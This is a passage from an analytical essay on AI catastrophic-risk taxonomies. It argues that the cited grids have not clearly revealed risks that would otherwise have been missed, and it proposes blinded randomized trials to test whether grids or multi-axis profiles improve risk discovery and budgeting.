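A filled cell can also give false reassurance. AISI knew that internet access carried a risk and had accepted it for earlier models, but by its own account it did not review that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable. Marking the risk on a grid would not have helped unless the grid also showed when the risk was last assessed.

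Avin and colleagues hoped that exploring neglected parts of their grid would reveal "unknown unknowns", but their paper does not report finding any. Turchin and Denkenberger come closest, crediting their grid with revealing neglected risks, but they did not compare it with a search without one. Critch and Russell say that their taxonomy brings out risks from unplanned interactions among many AI systems, but an earlier version of their main example, the production web, appeared two years before the taxonomy. None of these schemes therefore offers a clear case of a catastrophic risk that people found because a cell was empty and would otherwise have missed.

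None of the schemes provides the probabilities needed to set priorities. Even Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula requires users to supply the numbers.

### A trial with and without a grid

An experiment could show whether grids help people find risks. Researchers would randomly assign teams of similar experts to three groups. One group would search for catastrophic risks with no scheme, another with a short list such as misuse, accidents and structure, and the third with a grid. All teams would have the same time and background reading. Judges who did not know which method each team had used would then remove duplicates and rate each risk for plausibility and novelty.

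A grid makes it easy to produce ideas, so counting them would not be enough to judge whether it helps. Suppose teams without a scheme list 20 risks on average, 12 of them plausible, while teams with a grid list 60, 15 of them plausible. The grid has added three plausible risks, but also 37 implausible ones that somebody has to read and reject. That extra work might be worthwhile if one of the three were serious and new, but not if all three were minor variations on familiar dangers.

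Judges may also dismiss a risk that later turns out to be real. Researchers could check for this by keeping the lists and comparing them with what happens over the following years. It would be quicker to see whether a grid makes language models whose training data ended before July 2026 more likely to predict something like the AISI test. The results would be weaker evidence about human experts, who may search differently.

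A separate trial could test whether several axes lead to better decisions. Officials would read about the same cases, some with one label per case and others with a full profile across several axes, and then divide a fixed budget among remedies. Specialists who did not know which version each official had read would compare the budgets. If they preferred the budgets based on profiles, the extra axes would be worth the added effort. If they saw no difference, a single axis would be better because it is easier to remember and apply.
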